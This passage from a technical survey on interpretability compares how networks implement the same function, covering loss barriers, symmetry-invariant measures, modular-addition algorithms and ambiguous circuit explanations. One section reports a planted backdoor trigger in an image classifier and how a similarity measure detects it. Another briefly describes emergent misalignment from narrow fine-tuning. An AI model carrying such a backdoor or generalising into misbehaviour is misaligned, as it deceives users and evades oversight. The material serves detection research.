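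The barrier term's contribution is less clear. On CIFAR-10, the invariance term alone raised accuracy with a random cue from 23.6 to 69.3 per cent, and adding the barrier term raised it by only about 4 more points. The barrier term helped far more on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where accuracy with a random cue was 36.4 per cent with the term and 17.5 per cent without it.

The barrier term can also move a network across a barrier without making it ignore the cue. On a dataset that joined each CIFAR-10 image to a picture of clothing as the cue, a network trained without the invariance term scored 74.2 per cent when the cue was absent but 40.4 per cent when it was present. It had learned to treat the cue as evidence against the right class.

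### Flat lines between different solutions

The converse of the conjecture, that a straight low-loss path guarantees that two networks use the same features, does not hold in general. Lubana and colleagues point out that such a path can join any two solutions of a linear model, whichever features they use. The converse would have been even more useful to an investigator than the conjecture, because measuring the loss along one line could then have replaced a long series of tests.

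Suppose a model outputs w₁s + w₂b, where s stands for shape and b for background, and the two always agree in the training data. Every model with w₁ + w₂ = 1 then fits the data perfectly.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output when s = 1 and b = 1 | Output when s = 1 and b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |

The training loss is zero along the whole line, but the model at one end uses only shape and the model at the other uses only background.

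The earlier pair of ReLU units that computes f(x) = x for any t shows that two ends of a flat line can differ internally even when they use exactly the same feature. With the sign of t reversed, the pair satisfies

ReLU(x + t) − ReLU(−x − t) − t = x.

Increasing t from 0 to 1 changes two hidden biases and the output bias at a constant rate, so the path is a straight line in weight space. The output never changes, so the behavioural loss is zero along the line. But the kink, the point where the two units switch, moves from x = 0 to x = −1. The table shows what happens at the input x = −0.5.

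| t | First unit, ReLU(x + t) | Second unit, ReLU(−x − t) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

If inputs lie between −1 and 1, the second unit is on for half of that range at t = 0 and dead at t = 1. Ablating it at t = 0 changes the output at x = −0.5 from −0.5 to 0, but ablating it at t = 1 changes nothing. An investigator would find a circuit of two units at one end of the path and a single unit with a bias at the other, even though no loss barrier separates them.

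#### A theorem about the converse

Lubana and colleagues prove that if two networks with one hidden layer use features of different complexity, measured by the number of thresholds needed to decode a feature, then no reordering of hidden units gives a straight low-loss path between them. They present this theorem as confirming their conjecture in a simple setting, but it is a limited version of the converse.

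The theorem applies to networks that fit the data perfectly and whose outgoing weights are all fixed at the same positive value. As the incoming weights move along a straight line, each ReLU unit's activity on a given input either changes linearly or bends upwards. The output is the sum of these activities and has to stay constant. Upward bends can't cancel each other, so no unit can switch on or off partway along the path. Each unit must therefore be on for the same inputs in both networks, which, according to the paper, is impossible if the features differ in complexity.

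This argument doesn't cover the moving kink, because the kink's second unit has an outgoing weight of −1, so the bends cancel. Ordinary networks have outgoing weights of both signs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them either. Nobody has yet proved the conjecture, which would require showing that networks using the same features can always be aligned.

#### When the activations average too

Trained networks often behave more regularly than the moving-kink example. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) studied networks joined by straight low-loss paths, including some that had shared their early training and others whose neurons had to be reordered first. It described a stricter property, layerwise linear feature connectivity. *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity* (2023) defines this to mean that averaging two networks' weights gives the same average of their activations,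 in every layer and on every input.

The moving kink fails this test. At x = −0.5, the second unit's activity is 0.5 at one end of the path and 0 at the other, so it would have to be 0.25 at the midpoint to pass, but it is 0. Passing the test therefore gives more information about a network's internal computation than a flat loss does. It still doesn't show that two networks use the same features, since the model of shape and background passes exactly just because its output is linear in its weights.

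### Text classifiers that fall into clusters

Researchers who plant cues push networks towards different features. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found similar differences without doing this, in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They compared fine-tuned copies of BERT-base, a language model from 2018. Every copy started from the same pretrained weights, and only the order of the data and, in most cases, the random starting weights of the final classification layer differed.

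In one task, MNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. It can do well by checking whether the two sentences share most of their words, but this shortcut fails on pairs such as "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat". A diagnostic set called HANS contains many such pairs. The other two tasks are QQP, in which the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and CoLA, in which it decides whether a sentence is grammatical. Each has its own diagnostic set.

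Juneja and colleagues measured the loss at every tenth of the way along the straight line between each pair of models, using 512 ordinary validation examples. They recorded the highest barrier on any segment of the line, which they call the convexity gap, and used these values to sort the models into two clusters. They did not use the diagnostic sets in the sorting.

| Task | Models | Ordinary test, larger / smaller cluster | Diagnostic test, larger / smaller cluster |
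|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 100 | 84.4% / 83.9% | 30.1% / 9.6% |
| QQP (F1 score) | 100 | 0.879 / 0.872 | 0.436 / 0.424 |
| CoLA (Matthews correlation) | 48 | 0.601 / 0.600 | 0.537 / 0.576 |

The 12 models in the smaller MNLI cluster were nearly as accurate as the others on ordinary examples but much more likely to be misled by words shared between the two sentences. They behaved as if word order hardly mattered. Models in the larger cluster were more sensitive to syntax, though their score of 30.1 per cent was still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

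The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. On QQP, the clusters differed more clearly in ordinary performance than on the diagnostic set, relative to the spread within the larger cluster. The clusters may therefore reflect how well the models had learned the task more than which strategy they used. On CoLA, the smaller cluster contained only one model.

The order of the units doesn't seem to explain the clusters. Juneja and colleagues applied the matching method from *Git Re-Basin* to the units within each attention head, and it left every unit in place, as one would expect of models that started from the same pretrained weights. They acknowledge that a better permutation might exist. They didn't report testing the continuous symmetries of attention heads or the residual stream, but these should also matter less when models share a starting point.

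However, clustering the models by the distance between their weights gave similarly strong clusters, which also predicted performance on the diagnostic sets. The clusters might therefore reflect how far apart training had moved the models, with the barriers as a side effect. The relation between distance and barrier height was different within clusters than between them, which is some evidence that the barriers provide information that distance does not.

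Juneja and colleagues easily found curves of nearly constant loss between models from the two MNLI clusters, so curved paths again did not show whether two models used the same strategy. Models along these curves did badly on HANS. The clusters did not appear in RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but longer pretraining and did better on HANS. Different strategies in separate low-loss regions may therefore be typical of less thoroughly pretrained models rather than of language models in general.

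### Evidence from newer language models

Nobody seems to have repeated the clustering experiment on recent, larger language models. Related work suggests that flat lines between fine-tuned models are common and are weak evidence of how similar the models are. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), calls a shared pretrained starting point the most important cause of strong linear connectivity. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found that barriers between language models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) grew with longer training but stayed below 0.35 even for heavily overfitted models.

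Models joined by a low-loss line can behave differently. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) interpolates between the weights of an "Instruct" model and a "Thinking" model and gets working models in between, although the two originals reason differently. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), the line between two training runs of a text classifier had a barrier of only 0.7 percentage points in accuracy. The two classifiers still disagreed on 8.3 per cent of decisions. The midpoint disagreed with one on 4.2 per cent and with the other on 4.7 per cent, so accuracy can stay nearly flat along a line while one model's answers gradually replace the other's.

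*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives evidence on whether fine-tuning changes a model's mechanisms. It splits the effect of LoRA fine-tuning into a constant part, which is the same for every input, and a part that varies. Across 17 tasks and 18 language models, the constant part alone kept 85 per cent of the improvement on average. The constant part can't add a new way of telling inputs apart, so the original model must supply most of that computation. This fits the finding that ordinary fine-tuning often keeps old mechanisms. But the varying part alone kept 61 per cent, so the constant part is often sufficient but not strictly necessary.

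In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to try to reach solutions that fitted the narrow task equally well but generalised better, and found no strong examples. They tested only one fine-tuning task, so such solutions could still exist elsewhere.

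### How far to trust a barrier

Even if the conjecture is true of trained networks, it applies only when no symmetry can remove the barrier, and researchers can't try every symmetry. Li and Shen's better search removed most of the barrier that weight matching had left between the Pythia-1B models in the previous section. Anyone who had stopped at weight matching would have concluded that those models used different features. A barrier is the best evidence of different features when the two networks share a starting point, as in the fine-tuning experiments, or when the same alignment method has already removed the barriers between comparable networks known to use the same features.

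A low measured barrier can also be an error. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), a study of GPT-2 training, measured the loss at 21 points along each line and warns that this could miss a rise narrower than the gap between points. Juneja and colleagues used about half as many points, though they were looking for broad barriers.

If the line is flat, it shows only that averaging these two sets of weights doesn't raise the loss on the data tested. Lubana and colleagues suggest a stricter test that also measures the loss along the path on altered inputs. This would detect the change in the model of shape and background, whose output on a mismatched input goes from 1 to −1 along the line, but not the change in the moving kink example, where the output for each input stays the same along the path. Finding that difference requires looking inside the networks, for example by ablating the second unit at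 each end.

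## Can a symmetry-invariant measure tell different circuits apart?

To compare the circuits inside two networks, researchers need a measure that gives the same value for every equivalent copy of a network and different values when the computations differ. It should also apply to part of a network, such as one attention head. A measure that always equals 1 would meet the first requirement, so the difficulty is ignoring arbitrary differences in the weights while still detecting differences in computation.

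### The spectrum of an attention head

Mixing the channels inside an attention head doesn't change its value–output product M = W_VW_O, which determines what the head carries between tokens. Rotating the residual stream by R, once the normalisation gains are absorbed into the weights, turns M into RᵀMR. This changes the entries of M but not its singular values or eigenvalues. Either list, known as a spectrum, therefore meets the first requirement, invariance under these symmetries.

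Spectra do worse on the second. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, one for whether a word is plural and one for whether it has a capital letter. Three heads could then have these products:

| What the head reads and writes | Rows of M | Singular values | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads plural, writes plural | (2, 0), (0, 0) | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Reads capital, writes capital | (0, 0), (0, 2) | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
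| Reads plural, writes capital | (0, 2), (0, 0) | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |

The eigenvalues distinguish the last head from the other two because it doesn't write to the direction it reads. Neither spectrum distinguishes those two from each other, although they have different functions. Swapping the stream's two coordinates turns one head's product into the other's, so any rotation-invariant measure of M alone gives both heads the same value.

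The two heads differ in how they relate to the rest of the network. Let E be the token embeddings and U the matrix that turns the stream into output scores. The rotation changes them to ER and RᵀU, so the product EMU stays the same. If we ignore normalisation and later layers, each entry of EMU measures how much attending to one token raises the score of another, and these entries differ between the two heads. But EMU leaves out the query and key matrices, so it could be the same for a head that copies from the previous token and one that copies from the current token.

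### Comparing functions through their weights

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) propose tensor similarity, a measure for comparing whole networks. Besides symmetry invariance, they want the measure to be quick to compute and independent of any dataset, since a hidden mechanism may act only on unusual inputs. Ordinary networks don't seem to allow a measure with all these properties, so they use networks that multiply values together instead of applying the usual activation functions.

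In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit multiplies two linear functions of the input. Bilinear attention multiplies two sets of linear attention scores and has no softmax. The outputs of a network with any number of these layers are polynomials in its inputs, and a polynomial's coefficients determine it completely.

For example, a layer with one hidden unit can compute (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), and a layer with two can compute x₁·x₁ − x₂·x₂. Both equal x₁² − x₂². If we list a coefficient for each ordered pair of inputs, the first layer gives a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, −1), and the second gives rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). The cosine similarity between these matrices is 0.71. But x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same quantity, so only the sum of their coefficients affects the output. Averaging each matrix with its transpose gives rows (1, 0) and (0, −1) for both layers, which raises the similarity to 1.

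For polynomials of higher degree, the method averages over every order of the inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the similarity is 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. The similarity is therefore unaffected by reordering, rescaling or any other change that preserves the function.

The version used in the experiments also weights the coefficients so that the result equals the average agreement between the two networks' outputs on normally distributed inputs. The functions x₁² and x₂² share no coefficients, but their similarity is 1/3, which is above zero because neither function is ever negative. The measure needs no data, but it depends on the choice of input distribution.

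Writing out all the coefficients of a deep network's polynomial is impractical because each bilinear layer doubles the degree. Instead, the method computes a matrix of inner products between the two networks' units at one layer and uses it to compute the next layer's matrix. The last matrix gives the similarity.

#### Finding a hidden backdoor

In one experiment, the researchers continued training a classifier of house-number digits after adding a small black diamond to 10 per cent of the images and labelling those images "9". The network learned to answer "9" for 96 per cent of images with the diamond, and its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81 per cent. The table shows how well each measure separated checkpoints from before and after the change. Each value is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

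| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond worked best, but an investigator would already have to know about the diamond. Restricting tensor similarity to one output also showed which answer the backdoor affected.

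In a network learning modular addition, tensor similarity showed that the solution was still changing after test accuracy had reached 100 per cent. In a two-layer language model, it distinguished several periods of training, while other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

All these experiments compare checkpoints from the same training run, whose hidden units are unlikely to change places. They therefore don't test tensor similarity's main theoretical advantage, which is that it should also work for networks from different random starts. The evidence that the measure detects changes is also more thorough than the evidence about which components cause them. The measure can't be calculated for most current language models because of their activation functions.

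A more basic limitation is that tensor similarity compares functions rather than circuits. It gives the layers with one and two hidden units a similarity of 1 because they compute the same polynomial. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues want this result, but a researcher asking whether two networks reach the same answers by different algorithms needs another kind of measure.

### Comparing algorithms without describing them

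Sun and Toneva developed a method to tell different circuits apart, and it works on ordinary transformers. They make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then measure how well a linear map can turn one network's internal activity into another's. The resulting score, called congruity, is near 0 if each network is consistently closer to its own variants than to the other network. It is near 1 if the variants and the other network are about equally close. Linear maps can undo rotations, reorderings and rescalings, so these differences should have little effect on the score.

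To calibrate the score, they hand-coded six transformers, each using a different algorithm to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list first, and two count. They then generated 100 variants of each transformer, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting ones. Exact versions of all six would give identical answers, so comparing answers alone could not produce this result.

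They also compared language models on supplying the right person's name. Earlier studies had found one circuit in two GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of several sizes. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly close to GPT-2 models. The method doesn't require a description of the algorithm, but it does require example inputs and a good estimate of which components belong to the circuit.

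Another approach is to train a second network that takes the first network's weights as input. Its layers treat the first network's hidden units as an unordered set, so swapping them can't change its output. One simple function with this property multiplies each unit's incoming weight by its outgoing weight and adds the products. For 3·ReLU(2x − 2) + 2·ReLU(−x + 4), the sum is 6 − 2 = 4 in either order. Researchers have trained networks that take weights as input to predict a classifier's test accuracy and to recognise images that small networks encode. Training one to recognise circuits would require many examples whose circuits are already known, and a correct label still wouldn't explain the computation.

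### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is a harder test, because researchers disagree about whether networks learn one algorithm or two. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that add two numbers modulo 59. These networks usually place the numbers around several circles, each with its own angle w between consecutive numbers, so that the number a has coordinates (cos wa, sin wa).

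The "clock" algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs. This requires multiplication, since cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb. The score for each possible answer c is then

cos w(a + b − c),

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, and its direction depends on a + b. The MLP layer doubles the midpoint's angle, which needs only absolute values, a simple operation for ReLU units. The score is

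|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

The extra factor shrinks as the two inputs move apart. On an ordinary 12-hour clock face, the scores for the answer 8 would be:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Networks compensate by combining circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles. A clock network with three circles reached 100 per cent.

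Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance were proposed as measures to separate the pizza and clock algorithms. Gradient symmetricity compares how an output score responds to small changes in each of the two inputs' embeddings. It was 99.37 per cent in the pizza network, which had constant attention, and 33.36 per cent in the clock network, which had ordinary attention. Distance irrelevance measures how little the score for the correct answer depends on the difference between the inputs. It was 0.17 in the pizza network and 0.85 in the clock network. Rotating the embeddings changes neither measure, so both seem to meet the requirements in this case. But distance irrelevance depends only on outputs, and it separates the algorithms because they give different scores even when their answers agree.

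#### One algorithm or two?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are two naturally occurring algorithms. They trained 703 networks of each of four kinds, including the kinds said to learn clocks and pizzas. Before its activation function, a typical first-layer MLP unit computes

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ).

If φ and ψ are equal in every unit with the same w, those units respond only to the sum of the two points on the circle. The possible sums fill a disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If φ and ψ are independent, the units' activity keeps the positions of a and b separate, so it lies on a torus, the surface of a ring.

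Networks with constant attention and those with ordinary attention both learned nearly equal φ and ψ. The disc also appeared in the clock network published in the 2023 study. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side, without averaging or attention, learned the torus.

The researchers also computed each shape's Betti numbers, which count its connected pieces, loops and enclosed voids. These are 1, 0 and 0 for a disc; 1, 1 and 0 for a circle; and 1, 2 and 1 for a torus. Rotation and smooth stretching don't change them, so they meet the first requirement. But they were nearly the same for the supposed clock and pizza networks in every layer, so they don't tell the two apart.

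The 2023 measures didn't always separate individual networks either, but some differences remained. By the researchers' measure of distance between groups of networks, the two attention types were 0.78 apart in gradient symmetricity, and the largest distance between any two of the four kinds of network was 1.35. This seems inconsistent with their conclusion that the two attention types are very close under every measure. A few units in networks with ordinary attention also contained a term in a + b that averaging the embeddings can't produce, so attention did at least some multiplication.

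*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both clock and pizza networks as approximately carrying out the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions. In one pizza network, a unit that responds strongly to a number also responds to numbers about 4 away. A group of such units narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and groups with different spacings together narrow it to a single number. The two algorithms can therefore match at this more abstract level but differ in how they combine the inputs.

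### Steering training with the learning coefficient

The learning coefficient is another candidate, since its exact value is the same for every equivalent copy of a network. *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition* found that the estimated coefficient grew roughly in proportion to the modulus for networks that had learned to add, and to the square of the modulus for networks that had memorised a random table. The estimate therefore separates general solutions from memorised ones. But as described earlier, it barely differed between networks with four and seven parallel circuits, and nobody seems to have used it to compare clocks with pizzas.

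Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, studied two algorithms with equal training loss. Their transformers decide whether a sequence of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data leave out every wrongly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, such as "))((". A network can therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting ("Nested") or by comparing the two counts ("Equal-Count"). The omitted sequences show which rule it uses, because Nested rejects them all and Equal-Count accepts them all.

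At equal loss, Bayesian learning favours the lower coefficient. The coefficient depends on the data, so changing the data might change which algorithm wins. For each training example x, Wang and Murfet measured how giving it more weight would change the coefficient of each solution, written χ_N(x) for Nested and χ_EQ(x) for Equal-Count. To favour Nested, they would give more weight to examples for which

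χ_EQ(x) − χ_N(x)

is large. This simple rule is optimal if the two lists of values are uncorrelated and equal in overall size.

The researchers used the measurements to choose two kinds of sequence to add to the data. "Almost nested" sequences, such as "(())))", are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" sequences, such as "))(())", have two more parentheses of one kind than the other, and for most of their length, more parentheses have been closed than opened. Both rules reject all these sequences, so adding them doesn't reveal which rule is right. The researchers trained 100 new networks on each version of the data.

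| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 49.7% |

With more "almost nested" sequences, every network learned Equal-Count. As predicted, these sequences raised the coefficient of Nested solutions and barely changed that of Equal-Count solutions. The "almost equal" sequences shifted training towards Nested, but not for the predicted reason. They were expected to raise the Equal-Count coefficient, but they lowered both coefficients, and lowered the Nested one more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a calculation that assumes very small changes. In both cases, training moved towards the algorithm whose coefficient had fallen relative to the other's.

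The same approach can target a circuit. In the small language model with known induction heads, the researchers changed the weight of tokens that continue a repeated sequence. Ignoring the strongest examples almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Giving them four times the usual weight made the heads form earlier, and the model often developed three instead of one or two.

#### Why one number isn't enough

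These results show that the coefficient can help choose between two known algorithms, but it can't identify an unknown one. Models that output wx and wx² both have a coefficient of 1/2 if the data fix the value of w. The coefficient also changes with the data, as the parentheses show, so one algorithm can have many coefficients.

A list of responses to many training examples contains more information. Wang and Murfet assume that different algorithms produce different lists, which is plausible but unproven. Even a perfect method for matching these lists would group networks by algorithm without describing the algorithms.

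### When one network has many explanations

The discussion so far has been about whether two networks share an algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) question whether a single network has only one. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then tested every circuit within it. They found 85 "perfect" circuits, meaning circuits that gave all the right answers with the rest of the network removed.

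They then tried to describe each circuit's units as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 consistent descriptions per circuit. Even a single unit can be ambiguous. For example, a unit that adds two binary inputs outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. It is an OR gate if we count every output above 0 as "true", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "true". The rest of the network rules out some descriptions but usually leaves many.

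Starting from the algorithms gave a similar result. The researchers took two algorithms for computing XOR and looked for units that could hold each one's intermediate values. To test a match, they replaced those units' activity with their activity on another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had matches that passed this test perfectly, 159 in total.

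The median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

A symmetry-invariant measure can't remove this ambiguity, because the weights stay fixed throughout. But the ambiguity may be smaller than the counts suggest. Many of the circuits must overlap, and the same algorithm in two places counts as two incompatible explanations. The test for a perfect circuit is also lenient. A circuit has to give the right answers but doesn't have to match the original network's exact outputs, and the test doesn't check whether the network fails without the circuit.

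#### Stricter tests or looser goals

Choosing the smallest circuit wouldn't solve the problem, because Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation, and an extra unit seems a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. They suggest stricter causal tests, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving out any component. The adversarial removals in parameter decomposition are a similar test, and they exposed circuits that worked only in isolation. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) formalises a stricter relation in which each mechanism of the proposed algorithm, and not only the effects of interventions, must correspond to something in the network. Stricter tests should leave fewer explanations, but nobody has shown that they leave only one.

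Another reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it helps people predict or control a model. For example, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, learned a map from the important components of a Llama-3 model with 1 billion parameters to those of a 3-billion-parameter version. On tasks left out when learning the map, the predicted circuits scored 0.44 on average for how well they preserved the larger model's behaviour, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model and 0.25 for random maps. The method worked less well on models that differed more in size and on another model family. These results show that the predicted components are useful, but a different set might do equally well.

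A third possibility is to accept a whole class of explanations as the answer. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that, in its setting, data can determine hidden mechanisms only up to a relabelling of each hidden variable's values. This resembles a parameter symmetry, since the relabelling leaves the observable mechanisms unchanged. Extra assumptions narrow the class. For example, if the mechanisms have a suitable linear form, only changes of scale and origin remain possible.

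Sun and Toneva apply the same idea to whole networks. They count two interpretations as equivalent if the same set of networks could implement both, so it doesn't matter that each network fits several descriptions. But they also show that this definition gives absurd results unless the level of detail is fixed. Clock and pizza networks belong to the same class if the description of modular addition includes only that the network combines approximate remainders, but to different classes if it also specifies whether the network multiplies or averages the two embeddings.
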